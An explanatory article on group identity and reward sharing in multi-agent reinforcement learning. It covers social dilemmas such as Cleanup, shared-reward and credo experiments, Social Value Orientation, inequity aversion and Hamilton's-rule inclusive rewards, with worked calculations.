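# Group identity as a source of reward, and group-level agency, in multi-agent reinforcement learning

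## What does it mean to give a learning agent a group identity?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to increase its own reward. An agent has a group identity if it treats itself as a member of a group in a way that changes its rewards, its reasoning or both. The idea comes from social psychology. People often cooperate where selfish learning agents fail to, and psychologists attribute some of that cooperation, as well as a good deal of hostility, to group membership.

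One question is whether a group identity can shape what a learning agent finds rewarding, and whether the agent then behaves any better. The other is whether a collection of such agents ever has group-level agency, meaning that we can predict its joint behaviour well by treating it as a single agent pursuing a goal.

The phrase "identity-based intrinsic motivation" describes an idea that one has to piece together from work on shared rewards, social preferences, roles and joint reasoning. No established method has that name, and few of the researchers who did this work set out to study identity.

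### How several agents learn at once

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on a small game called Gathering, in which two players move about a grid and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a delay. Each player also has a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Firing the beam gives no reward, so its only benefit is that the remaining player has all the apples while the other is gone.

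A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action given what it observes, and the *reward* is the number it receives after each step. The whole arrangement is a *stochastic game*, also called a Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the chances of each next state from the present state and everybody's actions together, and a reward function for each player. Agent *i* learns to increase its expected discounted return:

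V_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + … ]

Here r_i(t) is the agent's reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so an apple 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

Their agents used *independent learning*: each learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other player as part of the environment. An agent estimates the long-run reward of each action. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries a random one, and keeps correcting its estimates using the rewards it receives. This is difficult because the other player is learning too, so the environment keeps changing. Although the reward included nothing for aggression, after 40 million steps the agents fired often in versions of the game where apples were scarce or where a hit removed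 the rival for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful.

### Social dilemmas and the Cleanup game

In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player's own payoffs are as follows.

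| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 |
| **Defect** | b = 2 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Game theorists label the payoffs R for mutual cooperation (1), S for cooperating with a defector (−1), T for defecting against a cooperator (2) and P for mutual defection (0). A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and a player has a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The payoffs here meet all of these conditions, including both greed and fear.

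In such a table, cooperation is a single move. Leibo and colleagues objected that cooperation in real dilemmas unfolds over time, so being cooperative is a property of whole policies, and often a matter of degree. They therefore defined a *sequential social dilemma* as a stochastic game in which some cooperative policies and some defecting ones, when they play each other, earn long-run payoffs that satisfy the same inequalities. Gathering met this definition: when they matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs of a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt a prey, also formed one. But the same factor encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other, so the payoff table evidently leaves out something that affects learning.

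Much of the later research uses a larger game of this type, Cleanup, introduced by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Five agents each get a reward of 1 for every apple they pick in a field. Apples grow only if a river some distance away is clean enough. Waste keeps accumulating in the river, and agents get no reward for cleaning it. Each episode begins with so much waste that no apples can grow. An agent at the river cannot harvest at the same time, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) puts this trade-off at the centre of the dilemma. Each agent therefore does best by staying in the field while another cleans, but if they all stay there, none of them gets any reward.

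To check that this is a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to free-ride by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward so that they would clean. They could then compare what one more cooperator and one more free-rider would earn for any given number of cooperators. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) includes a similar check that compares policies that clean and eat with policies that only eat.

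Hughes and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary selfish learners do badly in Cleanup. The first is that the agents have to arrive at a workable pattern of behaviour as a group, which no single agent can learn alone. The second is *credit assignment*, or working out how much an agent's own action contributed to a reward that others also influenced, and here the reward also comes late. An agent that happens to clean the river early in training gets no reward at that moment. The apples appear later, somewhere else, and another agent may well eat them. Trial-and-error learning strengthens whatever tends to precede reward, so agents learn to stay in the field and stop cleaning.

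Versions of the game differ, which makes scores hard to compare. The version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test games, has seven players and a beam that removes a player for 50 steps. In the original, the beam fines a player 50 points instead.

### Rewards that the task does not pay

The apples are *environment reward*, the reward an agent receives from the task itself. An *intrinsic reward* is an extra term, one that the designer adds or the agent computes and that the task does not pay. In the simplest case the agent learns from the sum

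r = r_env + α·r_int

where α sets how much the extra term counts. Two familiar examples concern a single agent. Curiosity pays for reaching states that the agent predicts badly, and empowerment pays for keeping many outcomes within its reach.

Researchers have also tried several social kinds of extra reward. Hughes and colleagues penalised inequality, with one term for earning more than the others (they call it a crude model of guilt) and one for earning less (envy). In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group had the guilt penalty, two began cleaning regularly and the total harvest rose. The envy penalty brought no such gain. The benefit of guilt disappeared when the researchers delayed its signal, which suggests that the penalty helps by giving agents feedback soon after an act whose consequences are distant. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*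 (2020) gives each agent a Social Value Orientation, a setting for how it weighs others' rewards against its own. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), the extra reward depends on how an agent's contribution compares with the average. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a reward for influencing what other agents believe.

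*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewards an agent for changing what other agents do. At each step, the agent estimates how much another agent's choice would have changed if its own action had been different, and it receives a larger reward for a larger difference. The reward does not depend on group membership, since influence over any other agent counts, and in principle harmful influence counts as much as helpful influence.

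*From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these rewards in Cleanup, using groups of five agents. Independent learners with no extra reward did worst. Curiosity and social influence rewards did only marginally better, and about as well as each other. Agents with a Social Value Orientation, which requires access to everyone's rewards, did better still, and a mixed population of them did best by a wide margin. Jaques and colleagues, by contrast, reported large gains from influence. Training time may explain some of the difference, because Xiang and colleagues stopped at one million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues phased in the influence reward over 20 to 350 million. The comparison is therefore good evidence about which rewards help quickly, but weaker evidence about which help in the end.

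Social rewards based on inequality aversion, Social Value Orientation or reputation relate an agent to all the others in the game. None of them distinguishes group members from outsiders or depends on whether the agent considers itself a member of a group.

### How people act as members of a group

The field has borrowed from *social identity theory* to draw that boundary. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) placed social behaviour on a scale from people dealing with each other purely as individuals, as old friends nearly do, to dealing with each other purely as members of groups, as soldiers of opposing armies nearly do. They doubted that either extreme exists, but held that the same person can move along the scale as circumstances change. For instance, friendships between boys at a holiday camp broke up easily once the psychologist Muzafer Sherif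 had put the friends into opposing groups.

The theory starts from *categorisation*, in which people sort themselves and others into groups. A person's own group is the *in-group*, and a group of others is an *out-group*. People draw part of their self-image from their groups and want those groups to compare well with others. An older theory explained hostility between groups by real conflicts over scarce resources. Tajfel and Turner accepted that such conflicts matter but argued that hostility can arise without them.

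Their best-known evidence is the *minimal group* experiment, in which group membership means almost nothing. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the version that Tajfel and his collaborators published in 1971, whose participants were 14 and 15 years old.

The participants, aged 14 and 15, guessed how many dots were on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant which group they were in, supposedly based on those answers but in fact at random. Next, the participants divided money between anonymous others, knowing only which group each person belonged to. They consistently favoured their own group, even when this meant a smaller total for everyone.

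The finding holds up fairly well, with limits. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though to varying degrees, and a meta-analysis in which the bias grew when experimenters made group membership more prominent. In *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm*, Maeda and Hashimoto (2020) had people play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and found clear favouritism only among those who had to decide intuitively; deliberation removed it. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticises the design because participants cannot go by merit, need or past dealings, and may simply do what they think the experimenter expects. It still seems safe to conclude that a category alone can influence people's choices when they have little else to go on. Otten (2016) credits the experiments with directly inspiring both social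 identity theory and its companion, self-categorisation theory, which explains when people come to see themselves and others as a group.

These teenagers already cared, at least a little, about the groups they belonged to, but a reinforcement learner receives its membership of the blue team as just another number in its input. Unless that number helps to predict reward, the agent has no reason to learn to treat blue agents differently from red ones. A designer who wants membership to matter for its own sake has to build it into the reward or into the way the agent reasons.

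### Label, category and "we"

Writers on learning agents use "identity" for three different things, and a result about one need not carry over to the others.

Sometimes an identity is only a *label* that lets agents tell each other apart. In the games of Leibo and colleagues, each player sees itself as blue, teammates as light blue and opponents as red, but the colours themselves give no reward.

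An identity can also be a role or social category. *Agents Incorporating Identity and Dynamic Teams in Social Dilemmas* (Tilbury and Hoey, 2022) proposes a version of Cleanup in which each agent is randomly made a river cleaner or an apple picker and has to discover which. A river cleaner removes more pollution at once, and an apple picker harvests more apples. The proposal draws on identity economics, a model in which people gain by acting as their category should. The work is preliminary and reports no results, but Tilbury and Hoey expect that identity alone would make the dilemma harder, because apple pickers would have even more reason to stay in the orchard. Teams are separate from identities in this design. Agents choose their teams, and teammates split all reward equally.

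A social category may change how an agent reasons without changing its reward. *Towards Social Identity in Socio-Cognitive Agents* (Rato, Mascarenhas and Prada, 2020) applies social identity theory to agent design outside reinforcement learning. The proposed agent would sort itself and others into social categories, and its interpretation of the social situation would determine which of its cognitive resources it used.

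Finally, identity can mean a sense of *"we"*. In Cleanup, an agent with this kind of identity would work out what the five agents should do as a group and then do its part, which is called team reasoning. A label or a category is not enough for this, because an agent could learn that it is a river cleaner and clean diligently only because cleaning brings it more apples.

A sense of "we" is a property of an individual agent, whereas group-level agency would be a property of the whole group, and either could occur without the other. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends empowerment to several agents and reports characteristic forms of group organisation in a pair of agents joined by a tendon and in a simulated flock, though no agent was given a social category to conform to. Whether such a flock pursues a goal of its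 own is a further question. Conversely, five agents could each reason as "we" but settle on five different plans and so fail to clean the river.

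## What happens when members of a group share their rewards?

The most direct way to make group membership matter to a learning agent is to pay the agent partly out of what other members earn. This is *reward sharing*. The designer replaces the agent's own reward with a weighted sum:

u_i = w_ii·r_i + Σ w_ij·r_j (summing over the other agents j)

Here r_j is agent j's environment reward, and w_ij is the weight of r_j in agent i's new reward. A selfish agent has a weight of 1 on its own reward and 0 on all the others. The learning procedure stays the same.

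In the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b, we can work out how much weight is enough. If the agent's reward has weight w_own on its own earnings and w_other on its partner's, cooperating costs it w_own·c and gains it w_other·b, whatever the partner does. Cooperating therefore pays when

w_other / w_own ≥ c / b

With b = 2 and c = 1, the partner's reward has to count at least half as much as the agent's own, but if b rises to 10 and c stays at 1, it only has to count a tenth as much.

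### Equal shares within a team

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided a population into separate teams and paid every agent the average reward of its team:

TR_i = (sum of r_j over all members of i's team) / (number of members)

Each agent shares earnings with its teammates but not with the other agents it meets. The earnings of other teams have no weight in its reward, so the teams are not playing against each other as two football teams would be.

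When would such an agent gain by cooperating with a partner drawn at random? Let ν be the chance that the partner is a teammate, and suppose that the agent has to choose before it knows. Radke and colleagues reason that two teammates who play each other split the proceeds. If both cooperate, each ends up with b − c. If only one does, the pair earns b − c in total, so each gets (b − c)/2, and if neither does, they get nothing. Cooperating with a teammate therefore adds (b − c)/2 to the agent's reward, whatever the teammate does. Cooperating with an outsider costs it c, again whatever the outsider does. On average, cooperation pays when

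ν·(b − c)/2 − (1 − ν)·c ≥ 0

Moving c to the right-hand side gives ν·(b + c)/2 ≥ c, and so

ν ≥ 2c/(b + c)

One of the paper's set-ups has 30 agents in five teams of six. The matching procedure is equally likely to pick a partner from any team, so ν is 0.2. With c = 1, the threshold is 0.67 for b = 2, 0.33 for b = 5 and 0.18 for b = 10. By this calculation, an agent should defect when b is 2 or 5 and cooperate when b is 10.

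The trouble is that the derivation does not match the reward the agents were trained on. It halves the proceeds of a game between teammates but charges an agent the full cost of cooperating with an outsider. In the training reward, both go into the same average over six agents. The paper does not do the calculation for that average, but it is short. Cooperating with a teammate costs one member c and gives another b, so the team's average rises by (b − c)/6. Cooperating with an outsider lowers the average by c/6. The sixths cancel, leaving

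ν·(b − c) − (1 − ν)·c ≥ 0, or ν ≥ c/b

This is the rule for two players again, with the chance of meeting a teammate in place of the ratio of weights.

| Benefit b (with c = 1) | Threshold in the paper, 2c/(b + c) | Threshold for the whole-team average, c/b | Chance of a teammate, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The difference matters because the paper's main claim about this game is that agents learn to cooperate despite an incentive to defect. At b = 5, five teams of six are exactly at break-even, which Radke and colleagues count as an incentive to cooperate. They tried six ways of dividing the 30 agents into teams, each at three values of b. Agents have an incentive to defect in 13 of these 18 cases under the paper's threshold and in 9 under the corrected one. The agents ended up cooperating in the 12 cases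 with b = 5 or b = 10, but the correction reduces the number in which they did so against their incentive from 7 to 4.

The paper's claim still holds, but a second mismatch with the experiment makes the threshold the wrong argument for it. Both thresholds assume that an agent does not know which team its partner belongs to, but in the experiment the agents could see this. An agent that knows can cooperate with teammates and defect on outsiders, and each of these raises its team's average at any value of b. In a single game, cooperating with a known outsider never benefits the agent's team. So if agents do cooperate with outsiders, they are acting against their incentive, at b = 10 just as much as at b = 5.

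### How the teams treated outsiders

Radke and colleagues trained the agents for a million episodes and repeated each experiment five times. In each episode, an agent met a partner, saw a number identifying the partner's team, chose whether to cooperate, and learned from its own team's average reward. When divided into five teams of six, agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates at both b = 2 and b = 5. They defected on everyone else at b = 2, but learned to cooperate with members of other teams too at b = 5. The other divisions into teams gave similar results at b = 5 and b = 10, and the population then earned about as much as when all 30 agents shared all their rewards. Agents without teams earned less than agents with teams in every condition.

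A follow-up paper, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023), suggests two causes for the cooperation with outsiders. Shared rewards vary less, and games between teammates give strong positive feedback for cooperating. Arithmetic on the team average supports the second cause. In a team of six with c = 1, defecting on an outsider gains an agent 1/6 of a point, whatever b is. Cooperating with a teammate gains it 1/6 of a point at b = 2, but 4/6 at b = 5 and 9/6 at b = 10. As b grows, agents are rewarded much more for cooperating with teammates, while the reward for treating outsiders differently stays at 1/6 and is mixed with the fluctuating results of five teammates' games.

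The agents also learn with a neural network, which tends to apply what it learns from one input to similar ones, so a habit of cooperating with teammates might extend to outsiders. If so, cooperation with outsiders is a mistake that benefits everyone, and agents might unlearn it if they trained for longer or could tell the teams apart more easily. These experiments do not show whether this is the explanation. Either way, the result differs from that of the minimal group experiments, where people favoured their own group merely because they had been assigned to it. Here, agents whose rewards gave them a reason to favour their own team stopped doing so when cooperation became valuable enough.

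### Small teams in Cleanup

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that shares all rewards with everyone only has to learn to choose one action, but in Cleanup the agents also have to settle who does what. Radke and colleagues compared four arrangements of six agents in Cleanup: no sharing, three teams of two, two teams of three, and one team of six. They trained the agents for 160 million steps, with eight trials for each arrangement.

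Without sharing, the agents did badly. In the trial the paper illustrates, five of them relied on a single cleaner. The agents did much better when all six shared rewards as one team, and better still in both arrangements with smaller teams, because of how they divided the work. In the single large team, usually four agents cleaned and two picked apples, though in two trials the split was three and three. With smaller teams, two of the six agents cleaned, which was enough to keep the apples growing, and the other four picked.

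This surprised the researchers because earlier studies had treated full sharing as the best arrangement. In one sense it is, because six agents that share everything each earn the most when the group does. If they found the smaller teams' policies, they would have every reason to keep them, but they lacked a clear enough signal to find them. In the large team, an apple is worth 1/6 to its picker and 1/6 to an agent cleaning the river, so a cleaner already gets a steady reward, and picking an apple itself makes little noticeable difference. This is a problem of credit assignment, and it gets worse as the team grows.

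Smaller teams also had a disadvantage. If two cleaners are enough, two teams of three can supply one each. With three teams of two, one team supplies none, and both its members pick apples while relying on the other teams to clean the river. So rewards were less equal with three teams than with two, though they were more equal in both cases than among agents that shared no rewards.

### Credo, or keeping something for oneself

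An agent need not choose between its team and everyone else. In their 2023 paper, Radke and colleagues give each agent a *credo*, a set of three weights that add up to 1:

R_i = ψ·(own reward) + φ·(team average) + ω·(average of the whole population)

Under the credo (0, 1, 0), agents share rewards equally within their team, and under (0, 0, 1), they share with the whole population. All agents in an experiment had the same fixed credo. The researchers tested all 21 credos with values in steps of 0.2, using six agents in Cleanup, split into three teams of two.

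The table gives the mean reward per agent for four of these credos. The middle columns, calculated from the formula, show how much reward one apple gives the agent that picks it, its teammate and each of the other four agents.

| Self, team, system | Picker | Teammate | Each other agent | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
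| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |

Agents did best when they gave 20% of the weight to their own reward and 80% to the whole population's, earning 33% more than agents with full sharing. Compared with full sharing, a self-weight of 0.2 doubles what an apple is worth to its picker. This drew two of the four cleaners into the orchard, while the other two still earned enough from others' apples to stay at the river.

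The other four credos in the top five gave most of the weight to the team. Among these, a self-weight of 0.2 made little difference, but 0.4 was too much. In a typical run with a self-weight of 0.4 and a team weight of 0.6, only one team divided into a cleaner and a picker, compared with two teams when the weights were 0.2 and 0.8. Radke and colleagues conclude that teammates do not need fully aligned interests to do well, and this game provides good evidence for that. It provides weaker evidence that selfishness is useful in itself, since a better learning algorithm might have found the same division of labour under full sharing.

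They also ran the prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents in five teams of five, with b = 5, varying the cost of cooperation and the chance of meeting a teammate. Agents with all their weight on the team learned to cooperate in five of nine settings, although the condition 2c/(b + c) favours cooperation in only one of them. The corrected condition, c/b, favours it in three (counting one tie), which still leaves some of the cooperation unexplained.

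Surprisingly, when cooperating required little sacrifice, agents with a self-weight of 0.2 cooperated more if the remaining 0.8 went to their team than if it went to the whole population. The population's average is over 25 agents, so a single game barely changes it. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.2 through its self-weight and raises it by only 0.8 × 4/25 = 0.128 through the population's average. If the 0.8 goes to the team instead, cooperating with a teammate raises it by 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. The paper's own condition does not account for this, because it treats the population's reward as if only two players shared it.

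The effect of a credo depends on the size of the group. A weight of 0.8 on everyone's reward can outweigh a weight of 0.2 on one's own in a group of six, but may not in a group of 25.

### How much sharing is enough?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the least that agents have to share. In their scheme, each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i ends up with

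u_i = s·r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ r_j

Agents share nothing at s = 1 and split all rewards equally at s = 1/n. The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. By the rule at the start of this section, this level is b/(b + c) for the two-player prisoner's dilemma, so with b = 2 and c = 1, players can keep up to two-thirds of their reward and still prefer to cooperate.

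Nobody can calculate this for a game like Cleanup, so Willis and colleagues measured it. They first trained selfish agents, starting with one player and adding others until there were seven. They then lowered s in stages and looked for the point where the total reward stopped improving. Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder, because sharing has to get the group to abandon a bad arrangement it has already learned.

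In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches, and a patch dies for good once someone takes its last apple. The group collected 208 apples on average when agents kept 46% of their reward, 295 when they kept 33%, and 540 when they kept 29%. Sharing more than that brought no further gain. In Cleanup, the total rose from 3,646 when agents kept 33% to 4,173 at 29% and 4,613 at 25%, then fell slightly as they shared more. The self-interest level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Cleanup, where full sharing would be 0.14.

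These figures are rough because each rests on only five training runs, and Willis and colleagues counted a setting as worse if the difference had a p-value below 0.1. In Cleanup, the 29% setting had a p-value of 0.06, so the more common cut-off of 0.05 would have raised the estimate by one step. The level also depends on the agents' earlier training. With agents that had only played alone, and so had not learned to act selfishly towards others, a slightly larger s also led to cooperation, though more slowly.

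Still, the result fits well with the credo experiments. In Cleanup with seven players, if an agent keeps 25% to 29% of its reward, its own apple counts for between 2 and 2.5 times as much as somebody else's. The best credo of Radke and colleagues, with weights of 0.2 on self and 0.8 on everyone, gives a ratio of 2.5. The two groups got these similar results with different versions of the game and different methods. In both of the games that Willis and colleagues used for a final check, training at the self-interest level also did better than full sharing. Like Radke and colleagues, they tentatively suggest that a larger stake in its own actions makes it easier for an agent to learn what those actions achieve.

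Sharing rewards slightly reduced performance in their third game, Externality Mushrooms, where agents choose between mushrooms that feed only the eater and mushrooms that feed everyone. The game turned out not to be a social dilemma, because eating the shared kind makes more of it grow, which benefits even a selfish agent in the long run. Selfish agents often failed because they had not discovered this, and sharing rewards does not solve that problem.

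### Agents that set their own weights

So far, a designer has chosen the weights by trying many of them. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) let each agent adjust its own credo. The agent has two policies, both learned by trial and error. One plays Cleanup as before. The other takes the agent's current credo and recent reward as input, and after every 96 episodes it either moves 0.2 of weight from one part of the credo to another or leaves the credo unchanged.

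Agents may now have different credos, so the method of sharing had to change. Each agent contributes reward to a common pool in proportion to the weight it gives the population, and receives reward from the pool in proportion to that same weight. Each team also has its own pool, which works the same way.

All six agents began with full sharing, which the earlier experiments had shown to be a poor choice. By the end they earned an average of 320 each, about 21% more than the 264 earned by agents that kept full sharing throughout. In the run the paper describes in detail, the group started with three cleaners and three pickers. One cleaner then shifted some weight to itself and its team and later became a picker, which gave the better division of two cleaners and four pickers. The agents ended up with quite different credos. Agents with a fixed credo of full team-sharing still earned more than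 the agents that changed theirs. Radke and Tilbury ran only four trials and call the results preliminary.

The arrangement also may not last. A cleaner earns no apples, so it loses nothing by giving the pot a high weight and gains a share of it. A picker that earns more than the others' average puts in more than it gets back, and would do better, at least at first, by withdrawing. If every picker withdrew, the cleaners would get no reward and have no reason to clean. Choosing how much to share is then a social dilemma of its own. The experiment started from full sharing, so it shows that agents can move from too much sharing to somewhat less. Radke and Tilbury leave for later the harder question of whether selfish agents would ever begin to share.

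Other designs let agents trade shares in each other's rewards or give each other rewards during play. Willis and colleagues object that agents must then learn when to transfer reward as well as how to play, whereas sharing a fixed fraction requires only one commitment in advance.

### Preferences about who gets what

Reward sharing makes an agent better off whenever others are. A designer can also give agents a preference about how rewards are distributed. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* does this with Social Value Orientation, which compares an agent's reward with the average reward of the others and expresses the comparison as an angle:

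θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If the agent gets everything, the angle is 0°. If it earns the same as the others do on average, the angle is 45°, and if it gets nothing while they earn something, the angle is 90°. Each agent has a target angle, θ_SVO, and loses reward for missing it:

U_i = r_i − w·|θ_SVO − θ|

The weight w sets the size of the penalty for missing the target angle. An agent with a target of 45° that earns 3 while the others average 1 is at about 18°, so it is penalized for a gap of 27°. The penalty would be the same if it earned 300 and the others averaged 100, because the angle depends only on proportions. When everyone in the group earns the same low reward, agents with a 45° target incur no penalty, and only the r_i term gives them an incentive to earn more.

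The experimenters trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. In Cleanup, populations where every agent had a target of 0° or 45° collected almost no reward, and those where every agent had a target of 90° collected 564 on average. Mixed populations with a mean target of 75° collected 1,939 and shared it far more equally, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality.

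The inequality among altruists arises because some agent still has to take the reward, even when every agent is supposed to leave it to the others. In practice, a few agents did nearly all the harvesting while the rest served them. Agents with different targets have less of this problem.

The paper attributes the high score to the diversity of the mixed populations, but the design makes this hard to establish. The uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° and 90°, and the mixed ones had means of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the high score could come from the diversity or from a well-chosen target. At 45°, the only value in both sets, the two kinds of population did about equally badly in Cleanup. In HarvestPatch, a harvesting game much like Commons Harvest, uniform altruists collected more than any mixed population (1,553 against 1,168 for the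 best mixed one), though their rewards were again very unequal.

Inequity aversion, the other preference of this sort, comes from behavioural economics. Hughes and colleagues start from this formula for N players:

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

The α term is the envy penalty and the β term is the guilt penalty. In a game played over time, two agents rarely pick an apple at the same moment, so comparing rewards step by step would be meaningless. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade, in which each agent's recent apples count most:

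e_j(t) = γλ·e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ helps determine how quickly past rewards fade from the running total. If an agent's running total is 10 and the other four agents have 2 each, then with β = 0.05, the value that worked best, the agent loses 0.4 on every step until the gap narrows.

For an agent that is ahead of everyone, the formula reduces to (1 − β)·r_i + β·(average of the others' rewards). This is an ordinary weighted sum, so guilt amounts to reward sharing that applies only to agents that are doing well. For an agent that is behind everyone, the formula reduces to (1 + α)·r_i − α·(average of the others' rewards), so envy gives the agent a reason to lower the others' rewards.

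Guilt helped in Cleanup, but in Harvest, where the danger is picking too many apples, envy helped instead. Agents could fine each other, and each fine took 1 point from the agent imposing it and 50 from its target. With α at 5, its best value, an envious agent that fines a rival 20 points ahead of it removes a penalty of 25 and loses less than 5 in total. Envious agents therefore fined the agents that picked too much, which learned to pick less. One envious agent in a group of five was enough to keep the apples growing. But the fines wasted a lot of reward, so the group's total reward improved much less than its harvest.

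Several recent papers try to improve on these preferences. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) models Social Value Orientation as the plain weighted sum α·r_self + β·r_other and adds a preference for fairness. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) considers dilemmas in which the agents' positions differ and equal rewards may be the wrong target. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) seeks cooperation among agents that don't observe others' rewards, whereas both the angle and the inequity penalties require those rewards as input.

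Another weakness of guilt, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, is that it works in Cleanup only if a large part of the population has it. Agents without guilt can exploit those that have it, and the formula treats both kinds of agent alike.

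## How does an agent know who belongs to its group, and how strongly?

An agent that gives weight only to members of its own group is harder for outsiders to exploit, but it has to know who the members are. The simplest solution is a label, like the team numbers in the prisoner's dilemma experiments of Radke and colleagues. The labels were always correct and did not allow for partial membership.

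Other researchers have given agents less information about who belongs to their group. Some compute how alike two agents are from a genotype that neither of them sees, so the agents notice the relationship only through their rewards. Researchers can also give agents a noisy measure of how much of each other's reward they share. In games with hidden teams, many players don't know who is on their side and have to work it out from what the others do.

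### Relatedness from a hidden genotype

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a condition under which evolution favours helping others. Suppose a gene makes an animal give up an amount c of its fitness (roughly, its expected number of offspring) so that another animal gains b. According to *Hamilton's rule*, the gene should spread if

r·b > c

where r is the relatedness of the two animals. In humans, r is 1/2 for siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Biologists use the term *kin selection* for evolution that favours help for relatives.

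Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built a reward on this idea. Each agent has a genotype, which is a list of n genes, and each gene is a whole number. The relatedness of two agents is their *Hamming similarity*, the fraction of positions at which their genotypes match:

h(i, j) = (number of matching positions) / n

Each agent then receives its own reward plus everyone else's, weighted by similarity:

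r*_i = r_i + Σ h(i, j)·r_j (summing over the other agents j)

Rosseau and colleagues call this the *inclusive reward*. It is reward sharing with a weight of 1 on the agent's own reward and h on each other agent's reward. In these experiments, the genes affect only this reward, not an agent's strength or how it learns.

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma have the genotypes 1111 and 1110. They match at three of the four positions, so h = 3/4. With b = 2 and c = 1, a player's inclusive rewards are as follows.

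| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 + ¾·1 = 1.75 | −1 + ¾·2 = 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 2 + ¾·(−1) = 1.25 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. With weights of 1 and h, the earlier condition for reward sharing becomes h·b > c, which is Hamilton's rule with h in place of r.

To test this, Rosseau and colleagues created 64 agents, one for each possible genotype of six genes with two variants each. Every agent repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against all 64, including itself. Agents could tell their opponents apart but could not see their genotypes, and each agent learned separately how to treat each opponent. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above c/b and to defect on the rest, as Hamilton's rule predicts. With b = 2 and c = 1, for example, under the rule each agent should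 cooperate with the 22 that share at least four of its genes and defect on the 22 that share at most two. The other 20 share exactly three, so cooperating and defecting with them give the same inclusive reward. Without the inclusive reward, all the agents defected.

The match with biology is not very surprising, because the rule follows from the reward by simple algebra. These agents were trained to maximize only immediate reward (their discount factor was 0), so they just had to find the better of two actions against each opponent, and the experiment confirms that they can. It also shows that agents can treat relatives better than strangers without representing relatedness, since each agent learned only which action to take with each of 64 individuals.

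### Favouring relatives without recognising them

In a second experiment, Rosseau and colleagues removed recognition, so an agent had to treat all its opponents alike. They relied instead on *limited dispersal*, the tendency of animals to stay near their birthplace and therefore near their relatives. They placed 64 agents in eight communities of eight, each community with its own three-gene genotype shared by all its members. Agents played only against their neighbours in a network. Two agents were neighbours with probability p_in if they belonged to the same community and p_out if they didn't. The ratio η = p_out/p_in measures how widely relatives are dispersed, and the researchers varied it while keeping the average number of neighbours at nine.

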